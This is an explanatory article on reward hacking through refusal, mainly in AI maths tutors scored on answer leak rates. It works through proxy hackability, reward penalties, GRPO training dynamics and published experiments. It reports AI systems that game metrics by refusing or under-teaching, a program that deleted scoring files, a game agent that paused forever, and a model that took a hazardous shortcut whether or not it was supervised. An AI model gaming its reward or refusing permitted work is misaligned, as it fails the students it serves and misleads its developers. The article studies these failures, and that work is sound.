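# Reward hacking through refusal and how to detect it

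## What is a "do not reveal" metric, and how can refusing satisfy it?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its measured score in a way that does not serve, or even harms, the goal behind the score. One way to do this is by refusing. If developers score a model on how rarely it does something bad, such as stating a falsehood or giving away an answer, the model can get a very good score by not doing the task. This is easiest to see in AI tutors, because developers want them to help the student without handing over the solution, and these two goals conflict.

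OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT setting that relies on guiding questions and hints "instead of providing answers outright". In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) gave their mathematics tutor a blunter instruction, "You must not reveal the answer to the problem to the student", and in the same prompt told it to guide the student to a complete understanding.

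To check whether a tutor obeys the first instruction, developers usually compute a leak rate, the share of tutoring dialogues in which the tutor gives the student the solution. A lower rate is better. Definitions vary slightly; *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026), for example, measures how often deliberate attempts to extract an answer succeed. Developers often use a judge, a language model that grades outputs according to written criteria, to count the leaks.

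Those criteria can be strict about leaks and still accept a reply that says almost nothing. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors treat different groups of students fairly, a tutor that answers "what is 2 × 12?" with "20 + 4" has leaked, just as if it had said 24. Saying only "Try breaking this down step by step" doesn't count as a leak, which is reasonable because it discloses nothing, but it also gives the student very little. By the same reasoning, a tutor that answers every question with "I can't help with that" has a leak rate of 0%.

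### Three tutors

It takes a second number to show what went wrong. The solve-rate gain is the student's rate of correct solutions after the dialogue minus the rate before it. Here are three tutors with both numbers:

| Tutor | What it does | Solve-rate gain | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | Works through the problem and states the answer | 36 points | 90% |
| Scaffolding | Gives hints and asks questions | 25 points | 10% |
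| Refusing | Says "I can't help with that" | 0 points | 0% |

In teaching, scaffolding means temporary help, such as a hint or a question, that leaves the key step to the student. The first two rows show rounded results from the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, described later, in which a language model simulated the student. The third row is hypothetical, since no tutor in their results refused everything. Its zero gain assumes that a student who gets no help from a dialogue solves as many problems after it as before.

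Ranking the tutors by leak rate alone puts the refusing tutor first, even though it teaches nothing, followed by the scaffolding tutor and then the telling tutor. Ranking them by gain alone reverses the order, so the tutor that does the student's homework comes first. Its 36-point gain overstates what it achieves, because the simulated student takes the final test with the whole conversation still in its input and can copy from it. The scaffolding tutor, which most teachers would want, comes second in both rankings, so a developer who uses either metric alone will never pick it.

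Going from telling to scaffolding reduces the leak rate by 80 points and the gain by 11 points, which seems worthwhile. Going from scaffolding to refusing eliminates the last 10 points of leakage, but also all 25 remaining points of gain.

### When a proxy is hackable

A policy is the rule that decides what to output in each situation. Here each policy is a trained model, so the table lists three policies. A reward is the number that training pushes a policy to increase. The true reward is what the designers want, which for the tutor is that students learn. Usually nobody can write down the true reward or measure it directly, so designers use a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in. The leak rate is a proxy metric that can serve as a test after training or, with its sign flipped, as part of the reward during training.

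Concern about proxy measures is much older than language models. Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

Current models readily show the gap between proxy and goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in small text-based grid worlds, each with an observed reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers intended. In a world with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini collected about 28 points of observed reward but only 13 of the hidden score, because it took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. This result is somewhat less damning because the prompts did not state the goal, but the gap grew when the researchers trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

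Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average. Two reward functions, with totals J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, the definition requires that some change of policy, from π to π′, raises J₁ while lowering J₂. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates this as the proxy assigning a strictly higher value to a strictly worse policy. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

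Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable. Leaving something out of a metric is therefore sometimes fine, but it isn't obvious in advance when.

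For the tutors, let the proxy be the share of dialogues without a leak, which is 10% for the telling tutor, 90% for the scaffolding tutor (π) and 100% for the refusing tutor (π′). Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy. The true reward has no number attached, but the definition only requires a comparison. If the designers prefer a student who gains 25 points, with an occasional leak, to a student who gains nothing, the true reward falls. In that case the proxy is hackable, and a tutor that switches from scaffolding to refusing is hacking it.

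Whether refusing counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers prefer. During an exam, where one leaked answer could void the result, they might prefer the refusing tutor, and then refusing would be correct behaviour. If telling leaves students worse off in the long run, a switch from telling to refusing could also raise both the proxy and the true reward. But the proxy is hackable if even one switch between behaviours raises it while lowering the true reward, and switching from scaffolding to refusing does this.

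The definition also depends on which policies are in the set. If the set contains only the telling and scaffolding tutors, the leak rate ranks them correctly and can't be hacked. Adding the refusing tutor makes hacking possible. A designer who considers only tutors that try to teach may easily miss this, but a language model can always refuse.

A verdict of "hackable" is weak evidence of trouble. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every policy, including those that act partly at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: one that gives every policy the same score, and one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Almost no useful metric is either kind. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the notion too restrictive and argues that a good definition should set a threshold of true reward, below which hacking has occurred. For a tutor, a sensible threshold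 might be how well a student does with no tutor at all, and the refusing tutor doesn't beat that. The definition establishes that a policy can get a better score by refusing, but Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### The general form

Nothing here is special to tutoring. The route is open whenever a metric counts bad events, those events occur only when the model attempts the task, and the model is free not to attempt it. Satisfying the metric that way is trivial avoidance. For the leak rate, a small decomposition shows the mechanism:

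leak rate = (share of dialogues in which the tutor tries to help) × (share of those in which it leaks).

The first factor is called coverage. Designers want to lower the second factor, but lowering coverage also reduces the product. The scaffolding tutor scores 10% because it always helps and leaks in one dialogue out of ten, while the refusing tutor scores 0% because it never helps, so its coverage is zero.

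Partial refusal can also lower the leak rate, and it may be harder to spot. A tutor could pick one dialogue in nine at random, behave there exactly like the telling tutor, and refuse in the other eight. Its leak rate would be 90% ÷ 9 = 10%, the same as the scaffolding tutor's, so the two would look equally good on that metric alone. But its gain would be only 36 ÷ 9 = 4 points, compared with 25 for the scaffolding tutor.

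Evolutionary computing produced clear cases of trivial avoidance years before anyone built a tutor on a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from the field, including several about GenProg, a system that repairs buggy software by evolving patches and favouring those that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another project, the score limited a program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In both cases, a program that did no work could not cause the bad event (numbers out of order, processor time used), and the tests permitted doing no work.

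A safety reward can have the same structure. One of the rewards in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was deliberately designed to give 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the accompanying image showed. This encourages over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

### How refusal differs from tampering and flattery

Many well-known reward hacks interfere with the measurement. In another GenProg example, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted those files, and every candidate then got a perfect score. This is tampering, in which the policy corrupts the process that produces the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

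Flattery exploits the grader's preferences without touching the test files. A model that has learned to agree with the user, or to pad its answers with confident formatting, gets a higher score than a more careful grader would give it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks by what the policy exploits. It classes flattery and padding as exploiting surface features, manipulating a judge as exploiting the evaluator, and rewriting tests as exploiting the environment.

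The refusing tutor doesn't need to fool the judge or tamper with the test. The judge reads a genuine dialogue and correctly reports no leak. The usual fixes therefore don't help much, since a more accurate judge or a tamper-proof test would still return 0%. The problem is what the metric doesn't measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) has a category that fits better, "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions", which it lists separately from exploiting a learned reward or manipulating the environment in which a model runs.

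Wang and colleagues explain the omission as a result of compressing a complicated goal into one number, which can give very different behaviours the same score. A tutor that brings every student to the solution through questions, without ever giving it away, has a leak rate of 0%, and so does a tutor that refuses everything. Collecting more data on leaks will not distinguish them.

### Withholding the answer is often right

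There is still good reason to tell a tutor not to reveal answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, which raised their practice grades by 48%. After losing access to it, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. This is good evidence against tutors that give away answers, and against judging a tutor by how many problems students solve with its help.

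A second group in the same experiment used GPT-4 with prompts designed to safeguard learning. Their practice grades rose by 127%, and the later harm largely disappeared. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that protecting learning means giving less help.

Whether a tutor's response is a leak also depends on timing. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that the same text can be a leak when the tutor should be helping the student work out the step, but proper teaching once a worked solution is appropriate. A tutor that withholds an answer for now and offers a hint instead is doing its job.

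The refusing tutor withholds help along with the answer. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, among 274 participants working on mathematics problems, those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for a control group with no help. A student with a refusing tutor is roughly in the position of that control group. Muttineni and colleagues guard against rewarding refusal by reporting, next to every leak rate, the share of problems that an honest simulated learner finishes. When they applied their defence to two small language models acting as tutors, that share stayed at 98%.

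## Why does training find refusal, and when does it not?

Whether training actually produces a refusing tutor depends on the reward, and on which behaviours the model happens to try while it learns. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutors for the student's success and subtracted a penalty λ (lambda) whenever a judge rejected the dialogue. Averaged over many dialogues, and with leaks as the only grounds for rejection, this comes to

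reward = gain − λ × leak rate.

The formula uses the student's solve rate after the dialogue instead of the gain. The tutor can't change the solve rate before the dialogue, so both measures rank tutors the same way.

### The price of a leak

λ sets the price of a leak. At λ = 1, one leaked dialogue cancels out the reward for taking one student from no chance of solving the problem to certainty. With gains written as fractions, the telling tutor earns 0.36 − 0.9λ, the scaffolding tutor earns 0.25 − 0.1λ, and the refusing tutor earns 0 whatever λ is.

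| Tutor | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 1, judge flags 30% of scaffolded dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | 0.27 | −0.54 | −2.34 | −0.54 |
| Scaffolding | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling earns more reward than scaffolding when λ is below 0.11 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.14. Refusing earns more than scaffolding when λ is above 0.25 ÷ 0.1, or 2.5. Between those values, scaffolding earns the most. More generally, a tutor earns more than a refuser only when λ is smaller than the tutor's gain divided by its leak rate.

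Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues got the telling tutor by training with λ = 0 and the scaffolding tutor with λ = 0.75, which fits these thresholds. They never set λ above 1.5. In the limit of a very large λ, only the judge's verdict matters, and a refusing tutor may do very well on that. They describe this limit, less accurately, as the case where only pedagogy matters.

The thresholds also hold only if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose it flags some of the scaffolding tutor's good dialogues, perhaps because a hint looks too much like a solution, so that 30% of them count as leaks instead of 10%. The tutor now earns 0.25 − 0.3λ, and refusing earns more above λ ≈ 0.83, even though the teaching is the same. False alarms don't affect the refusing tutor, because it writes nothing that resembles a leak. They can barely lower the telling tutor's reward, since the judge already flags 90% of its dialogues.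 They mostly hurt the tutor that gives hints, which pushes the policy towards refusal.

They also shrink the range of λ in which scaffolding is the best of the three. With an accurate judge, that range is 0.14 to 2.5. If the judge flags 30% of the scaffolding dialogues, the range is only about 0.18 to 0.83, which barely includes the 0.75 that produced the scaffolding tutor. If the judge flagged more than 62.5% of them, no λ would make scaffolding the best.

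A judge can reach 30% without being terrible, because it only has to reject about 22% of the dialogues that contain no leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used two judge prompts, sampled two verdicts from each, and accepted a dialogue only if all four verdicts were favourable. If each verdict wrongly rejected 6% of good dialogues, and the errors were independent, 22% of good dialogues would get at least one rejection. Errors by the same judge on the same dialogue probably overlap, so the true figure for such a judge would be lower. This estimate is arithmetic rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that requiring unanimous approval causes more good dialogues to be rejected.

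### Different reasons why refusing pays

Training can find refusal because λ, the weight on the leak penalty, is too high. Lowering λ helps only if the reward also has a term for helping. A tutor trained only on −λ × leak rate does best by refusing at every positive λ, because teaching can lower its reward but never raise it.

Refusing also has an advantage because the judge accepts it, so the refusing tutor in the table is never penalised. If the judge rejected refusals as often as scaffolded dialogues, both tutors would receive the same penalty and only the scaffolding tutor would earn any other reward, so refusing would score lower at every λ. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues partly addressed this. One of their two judge prompts covers helpfulness and instructs the judge to reject empty or cut-off messages and unnatural conversations. But it also favours concise messages and having the student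 do most of the talking, and it doesn't mention a tutor that politely declines, so it's hard to guess how a judge would apply it to one.

The last reason is that refusal is easier to learn than good scaffolding. To scaffold well, the tutor has to find the student's mistake, pick a hint that helps, and stop short of the key step, and even then the result depends on the student and the judge. A refusal is one short sentence that works on every problem and earns the same reward each time. A model can therefore learn to refuse before it learns to scaffold well, even if scaffolding would eventually earn more.

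Çağatan and Zhao saw something similar in one of their grid worlds, an island where the model should walk to a goal without stepping into the water. The model lost one point per step, and reaching either the goal or the water ended the episode. Their smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering around and failing. Giving the models finer feedback on individual steps didn't help. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal in one training run but not in others. Ending the task early scored better than a clumsy attempt for the same reason that refusing can score better than clumsy teaching, although no model refused anything here.

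### How comparing samples reinforces a refusal

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods let the model produce outputs, score them, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. GRPO judges each output against others for the same prompt. For the tutor, one step of training works like this:

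1. The tutor holds eight separate dialogues with the simulated student about the same problem.
2. Each dialogue receives a single reward at the end.
3. GRPO subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the dialogue's advantage.
4. The update makes everything the tutor wrote in a dialogue with a positive advantage more likely, and everything it wrote in a dialogue with a negative advantage less likely.

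Suppose λ = 1 and the problem is so hard that the student gains nothing in any of the eight dialogues. The tutor tries to teach in seven of them and refuses in the eighth. The judge flags three of the seven attempts. Those three each earn −1, and the other five dialogues, including the refusal, earn 0. The average is −0.375, so the refusal gets an advantage of about +0.77, while each flagged dialogue gets −1.29. The refusal taught the student nothing, but it beat the average, so the update makes refusing more likely. Later groups will contain slightly more refusals, which the same process will reinforce.

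On an easier problem, the same refusal earns a below-average reward. If the seven teaching dialogues each raise the solve rate by 50 points and the judge flags one of them, the average reward is about 0.31 and the refusal's advantage is −0.90. Whether refusal becomes more common during training therefore depends on the mix of problems. The model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained as a tutor could itself solve only 66% of the problems in their dataset, so its hints probably didn't help much on many of them.

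GRPO can also train the tutor away from refusing, even when refusing has the higher average reward. Take λ = 3, where scaffolding averages −0.05 and refusing 0, and assume for simplicity that every scaffolded dialogue gains exactly 25 points. In a group of seven scaffolded dialogues and one refusal, there is a 48% chance that the judge flags none of the seven. The refusal then has the lowest reward, and dividing its small shortfall by the tiny standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.6. If the judge flags one dialogue, the large penalty raises the standard deviation, and the refusal's advantage is only +0.16. The net effect, averaged over all possible groups, is to make refusal less likely. The λ thresholds show which tutor earns the highest average reward, but GRPO won't necessarily produce that tutor.

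*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related distortion in question answering, where a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ, and declining to answer (abstaining) 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q), so the model should answer only if q is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). For λ = 4.5 that is 82%. But once the model almost always abstains, a typical group contains at most one answer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the size of that answer's reward and leaves only the sign, as if λ were 1. GRPO now encourages answering whenever q is above 50%, including between 50% and 82%, where the designers wanted the model to abstain. For questions in that range, how often the model ends up answering depends mainly on the group size and little on the penalty the designers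 chose.

If every sample in the group is a refusal, the group produces no update. *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that must decide whether to intervene, points out that when all the samples for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Eight identical refusals earn the same reward, so a tutor that refuses in all eight samples on every problem gets no signal from the reward that teaching would have been better.

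### What holds refusal back

A task reward is the most direct protection against refusal. If attempts at teaching earn more than zero on average, a refusal usually falls below the group average and training suppresses it. But at the start of training, attempts may well earn less than zero. Before any training, the tutor model of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues raised the solve rate by 11.3 points and leaked in 29.3% of dialogues, so by the formula it would have earned less than a refuser at any λ above about 0.39. They trained tutors at several higher values, up to 1.5, and none refused everything.

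The most likely explanation is that the starting model hardly ever refused. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces, and an ordinary chat model given a maths problem and told to teach will nearly always try. Each training run covered about 2,000 problems with eight dialogues each, or 16,000 dialogues. If the starting model refused once in 1,000 dialogues, a run would contain about 16 refusals at that rate. If it refused once in 100,000, most runs would contain none. Meanwhile, the model would produce and learn from thousands of hints of varying quality.

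Çağatan and Zhao observed the same limit, with worse results. In the grid world with the hazardous shortcut, their models never learned the safe route because they never tried it. They found the shortcut immediately, and training reinforced it. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. A lack of exploration protects a tutor that starts out helpful from learning to refuse, but it would also make it hard for a tutor that starts out refusing to discover teaching.

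Most training of this kind also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which uses GRPO to teach models when to abstain, describes the usual form. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how different the trained model's output probabilities are from the starting model's. If the starting model is helpful, a shift toward refusing should incur a large penalty.

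In practice, the KL penalty for always refusing is small. If the starting model refuses with probability ρ, a policy that always refuses can have a KL divergence as low as ln(1/ρ), which is 6.9 for a model that refuses once in 1,000 dialogues. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, so the penalty for total refusal, counted over whole dialogues, could be as low as 0.007, far less than the 0.25 at stake in the task reward. If the starting model refused only once in a million dialogues, the penalty could still be as low as 0.014.

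Che and colleagues found a further problem with relying on this penalty. Let p be the probability that the model answers, and v the internal number that determines it, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵛ). If answering earns m on average and v started at v₀, the combined push on v is

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second is the KL penalty, which pulls the model back. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model approaches total refusal, the penalty's pull back toward answering therefore weakens along with the effect of the reward. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would avoid this, because the penalty would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but standard training doesn't measure it that way.

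This alone doesn't produce total refusal. Che and colleagues show that if each question had its own v, the model would settle close to the sensible policy of refusing the questions it would probably get wrong and answering the others. Total refusal arises when questions share parameters and answering everything loses on average. The hard questions then push the model towards refusing the easy ones too.

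The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would earn a negative average reward. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, across 500 questions it knew well, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to respond, it still got 94–97% of them right. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. By their analysis, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the collapse would have looked like progress on the training curve.

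The collapse isn't always permanent. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, stopped answering just as quickly but recovered after about 6,000 steps. By the end its median was back at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. This was a single run, so it's hard to say how often recovery happens.

It's uncertain how much of this carries over to tutors. Che and colleagues penalized wrong answers, not leaks, and chose the mix of questions to make the collapse occur. They also made refusing extremely easy to find by requiring the model's first token (a word or piece of a word) to be one of two, one for answering and one for refusing. A tutor would have to come up with a refusal in its own words, which they didn't test. The paper mentions two earlier projects that used the same kind of score with λ = 1 and reduced false answers without runaway refusal, perhaps because answering still earned a positive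 reward on average in those projects' training data. The experiment is strong evidence that a KL penalty and a helpful starting model can fail to prevent refusal, but much weaker evidence that they usually fail.

### Older versions of the problem

Economists have studied this problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone for a job with several parts when some are hard to measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers paid this way to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

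Their clearest result concerns a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and cares only about the total, not how it is split between speed and care. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed earn more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all the time on speed and the job is worthless. A penalty for speed also fails, because the contractor then neglects speed altogether and works fewer hours. With a fixed wage, the contractor is indifferent and willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner values speed and can measure it.

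Here, not leaking corresponds to speed, and teaching corresponds to care. The comparison isn't perfect, since a language model has no wage or working hours. But the result depends on a contractor who will do some careful work without being paid extra for it, and a chat model already inclined to help is similar. A reward for not leaking can destroy that inclination. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that a task can be encouraged either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. A developer who can't measure teaching can only do the second, which means lowering λ.

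Their argument depends on the two tasks competing, and refusal is the case where the tasks compete completely. They find that rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive when doing one task makes the other easier. This could apply to tutoring too, if a tutor that plans its hints carefully both leaks less and teaches more.

A well-known early case in machine learning is a program that played old Nintendo games. It used a short recording of a person playing to find values in the game's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that raised them further. This worked well on Super Mario Bros. but very badly on Tetris. There the program never completed a line and dropped pieces haphazardly, probably because placing a piece immediately scored a few points. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Pausing prevented the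 loss, and nothing in the program's objective required it to keep playing.

Pausing sometimes helped the same program. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when every continuation it had found looked bad, until its random search found a good one. It then resumed and killed three monsters. The programmer had met a cruder version of the problem during development, when "press no buttons" took over the whole search because waiting increased some internal counters and so counted as progress. To guard against this, the programmer capped the weight of any one button sequence and always kept some completely random sequences in the search. The program searched for moves during play and didn't train a policy, so it's a precedent for the incentive more than for the learning process.

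Research on side effects has studied the problem of inaction more generally. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that should complete a task without needless damage, such as crossing a room without breaking a vase. A strict rule against irreversible changes is too restrictive, because the agent could never break eggs for an omelette, however large the reward. They instead subtracted a penalty from the task reward, giving task reward − β × deviation, where β is now the weight of the side-effect penalty. The deviation measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, which can be the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. With this baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, like the refusing tutor.

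Choosing the weight is again difficult. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that too high a weight produces an agent that does nothing and too low a weight may permit harm, and suggests starting high and lowering the weight until the agent completes the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that this can fail because a fixed step down may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. It cites Armstrong and Levinstein, who had noted that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. For the three tutors, the top of the useful range is about 18 times the bottom with an accurate judge, and between four and five times with the false alarms, so repeatedly halving λ would still land inside it. A worse judge could make the range narrow enough for halving to miss.

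Krakovna and colleagues proposed better ways to measure the damage. A simple measure gives any irreversible act the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder it becomes to reach other states, so it penalizes small necessary changes less than large ones. They also compared the result of each action with doing nothing at that step, rather than doing nothing from the start. This removed an incentive to rescue a vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back where it would break. In their grid worlds, the combination avoided the bad behaviours they tested for. But they still had to choose β, so they tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A developer who had such a measure for teaching could train on it directly.

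Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where taking no action means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. They suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but admit that such a baseline is hard to define without tailoring it to the task.

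## Have trained tutors scored well by teaching less?

Trained tutors have, to some extent, scored well by teaching less, although no published experiment seems to have trained a tutor into refusing outright. The best evidence comes from the experiment behind the three-tutor example, in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor without rewarding it for the student's success, so it had little to optimise except the judges' approval.

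### The experiment

The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the simulated student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about the same size. The researchers picked maths problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time, and kept 500 of them for testing. Some dialogues began with the student's attempt at a solution and others with a message from the tutor. Each lasted at most 16 turns. The student then wrote eight full solutions, and its solve rate was the share that were correct.

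One model judged the dialogues during training, and a model from a different family counted the leaks in the final test, so a tutor couldn't do well on the test just by learning the training judge's quirks. A separate model trained to recognise good teaching also gave the tutor's messages a pedagogy score, which was used only for evaluation.

Most of the tutors were trained with the reward described earlier. In a "hard" version, a rejected dialogue earned exactly −λ, however well the student did afterwards. Some tutors could also write private reasoning before each message.

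| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leak rate | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard, λ = 1, with reasoning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| Solve reward removed | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

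### Does a higher penalty reduce teaching?

Doubling λ from 0.75 to 1.5 cut the gain by 4.1 points and the leak rate by 5.2 points. The fall in leaks could explain the whole drop in gain, so the tutor may not have taught less. The student can copy a leaked answer in the final test, so each leak can turn a certain failure into a certain success. Removing 5 leaks per 100 dialogues could lower the gain by up to 5 points even if the tutor taught just as well in all the other dialogues. Fewer leaks could also explain the whole of the much larger drop in gain between λ = 0 and λ = 0.75.

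The results are also noisy. The tutor with λ = 1 leaked in 18.4% of dialogues, compared with 10.6% for λ = 0.75, even though its penalty was higher. The tutor with λ = 1.25 had a gain of 29.1 points, more than either of them. With 500 test problems, chance variation in the test alone is unlikely to produce a 7.8-point gap in leak rates, so results probably vary between training runs too, and a difference of a few points between two rows may not mean much.

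The comparison between the λ = 1.5 tutor and the hard tutor without reasoning is more informative. Their leak rates are nearly the same, at 5.4% and 5.3%, but their gains are 21.2 and 12.6 points, so fewer leaks can't explain the gap. The cause is unclear, since the hard tutor with reasoning did nearly as well as the λ = 1.5 tutor, and one unlucky training run might have produced the gap. A developer who looked only at leak rates would have no reason to prefer one tutor over the other.

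A low leak rate can also hide bad teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a dialogue with the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses the square root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the square key would have given. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor told the student that the answer was 81, and then praised the student for working it out alone. It avoided leaking the correct answer only because its own answer was wrong.

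### Removing the reward for solving

Without the solve reward, a polite refusal scores as high as an excellent lesson if the judges accept both. All the tutors in the experiment also got a bonus of 0.1 for ending the dialogue before the turn limit, which slightly favours stopping early.

This tutor leaked in only 3.4% of dialogues, and its gain was 7.6 points. The size of the drop is unclear because the researchers don't specify which hard tutor they removed the solve reward from. The gain fell from 12.6 points (a 40% drop) if it was the tutor without reasoning, or from 20.5 points (a 63% drop) if it was the one with reasoning.

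Fewer leaks can explain at most 1.9 points of the smaller drop, leaving at least 3.1 unexplained, and at most 3.5 points of the larger drop, leaving at least 9.4. Variation between training runs could easily cause a loss of 3.1 points, but a loss of 9.4 would be much better evidence that the tutor taught less.

The gain fell from 11.3 points with the untrained model to 7.6 with the tutor trained without a solve reward, but this is weak evidence that the trained tutor taught less. The untrained model leaked in 29.3% of dialogues, and students copying from those leaks could account for most of its gain. In the dialogues where neither leaked, the trained tutor may even have taught better.

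Its pedagogy score of 3.9 is more worrying, because the λ = 0.75 tutor got the same score with a gain more than three times as large. So a score designed to measure teaching quality didn't reflect the difference either, probably because it is based on what the tutor writes, and a message can look like good teaching without getting the student any closer to the solution.

A gain of 7.6 points suggests that the tutor was still giving some help. This isn't certain, because a student might improve a little just by trying again, and the researchers didn't test a tutor that always refuses. But some teaching was likely to survive, since the starting model tended to teach and the run had only about 300 updates in which to change that. The helpfulness judge, which rejects empty messages, may also have kept the tutor talking. Removing the solve reward takes away the incentive to teach but adds little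 incentive to stop, because a harmless hint that the judges accept earns the same reward as a refusal.

### What about LearnLM?

LearnLM is Google's family of models for teaching. The two versions in the table have the lowest leak rates, the highest pedagogy scores and the lowest gains. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM 2.0 "might overpenalize leaking", which would make it less useful to students who need more direct guidance. The result for LearnLM 1.5 Pro is even more suspicious. Its gain is only 1.5 points, and a random mix of the λ = 0 tutor and refusals would gain 1 point at the same leak rate.

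I don't think this is good evidence of refusal, though. Google didn't train LearnLM on this reward, so the two rows don't show what a leak penalty does in training, and the remark about overpenalising is a guess based on the low gain. Low gains have other causes too. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an even smaller open model, had a gain of only 5.2 points while leaking in 34.6% of dialogues, so too much restraint clearly wasn't its problem. LearnLM's high pedagogy scores are also hard to reconcile with flat refusals. They fit better with a tutor that asks sensible questions which this particular student doesn't manage to use in at most 16 turns.

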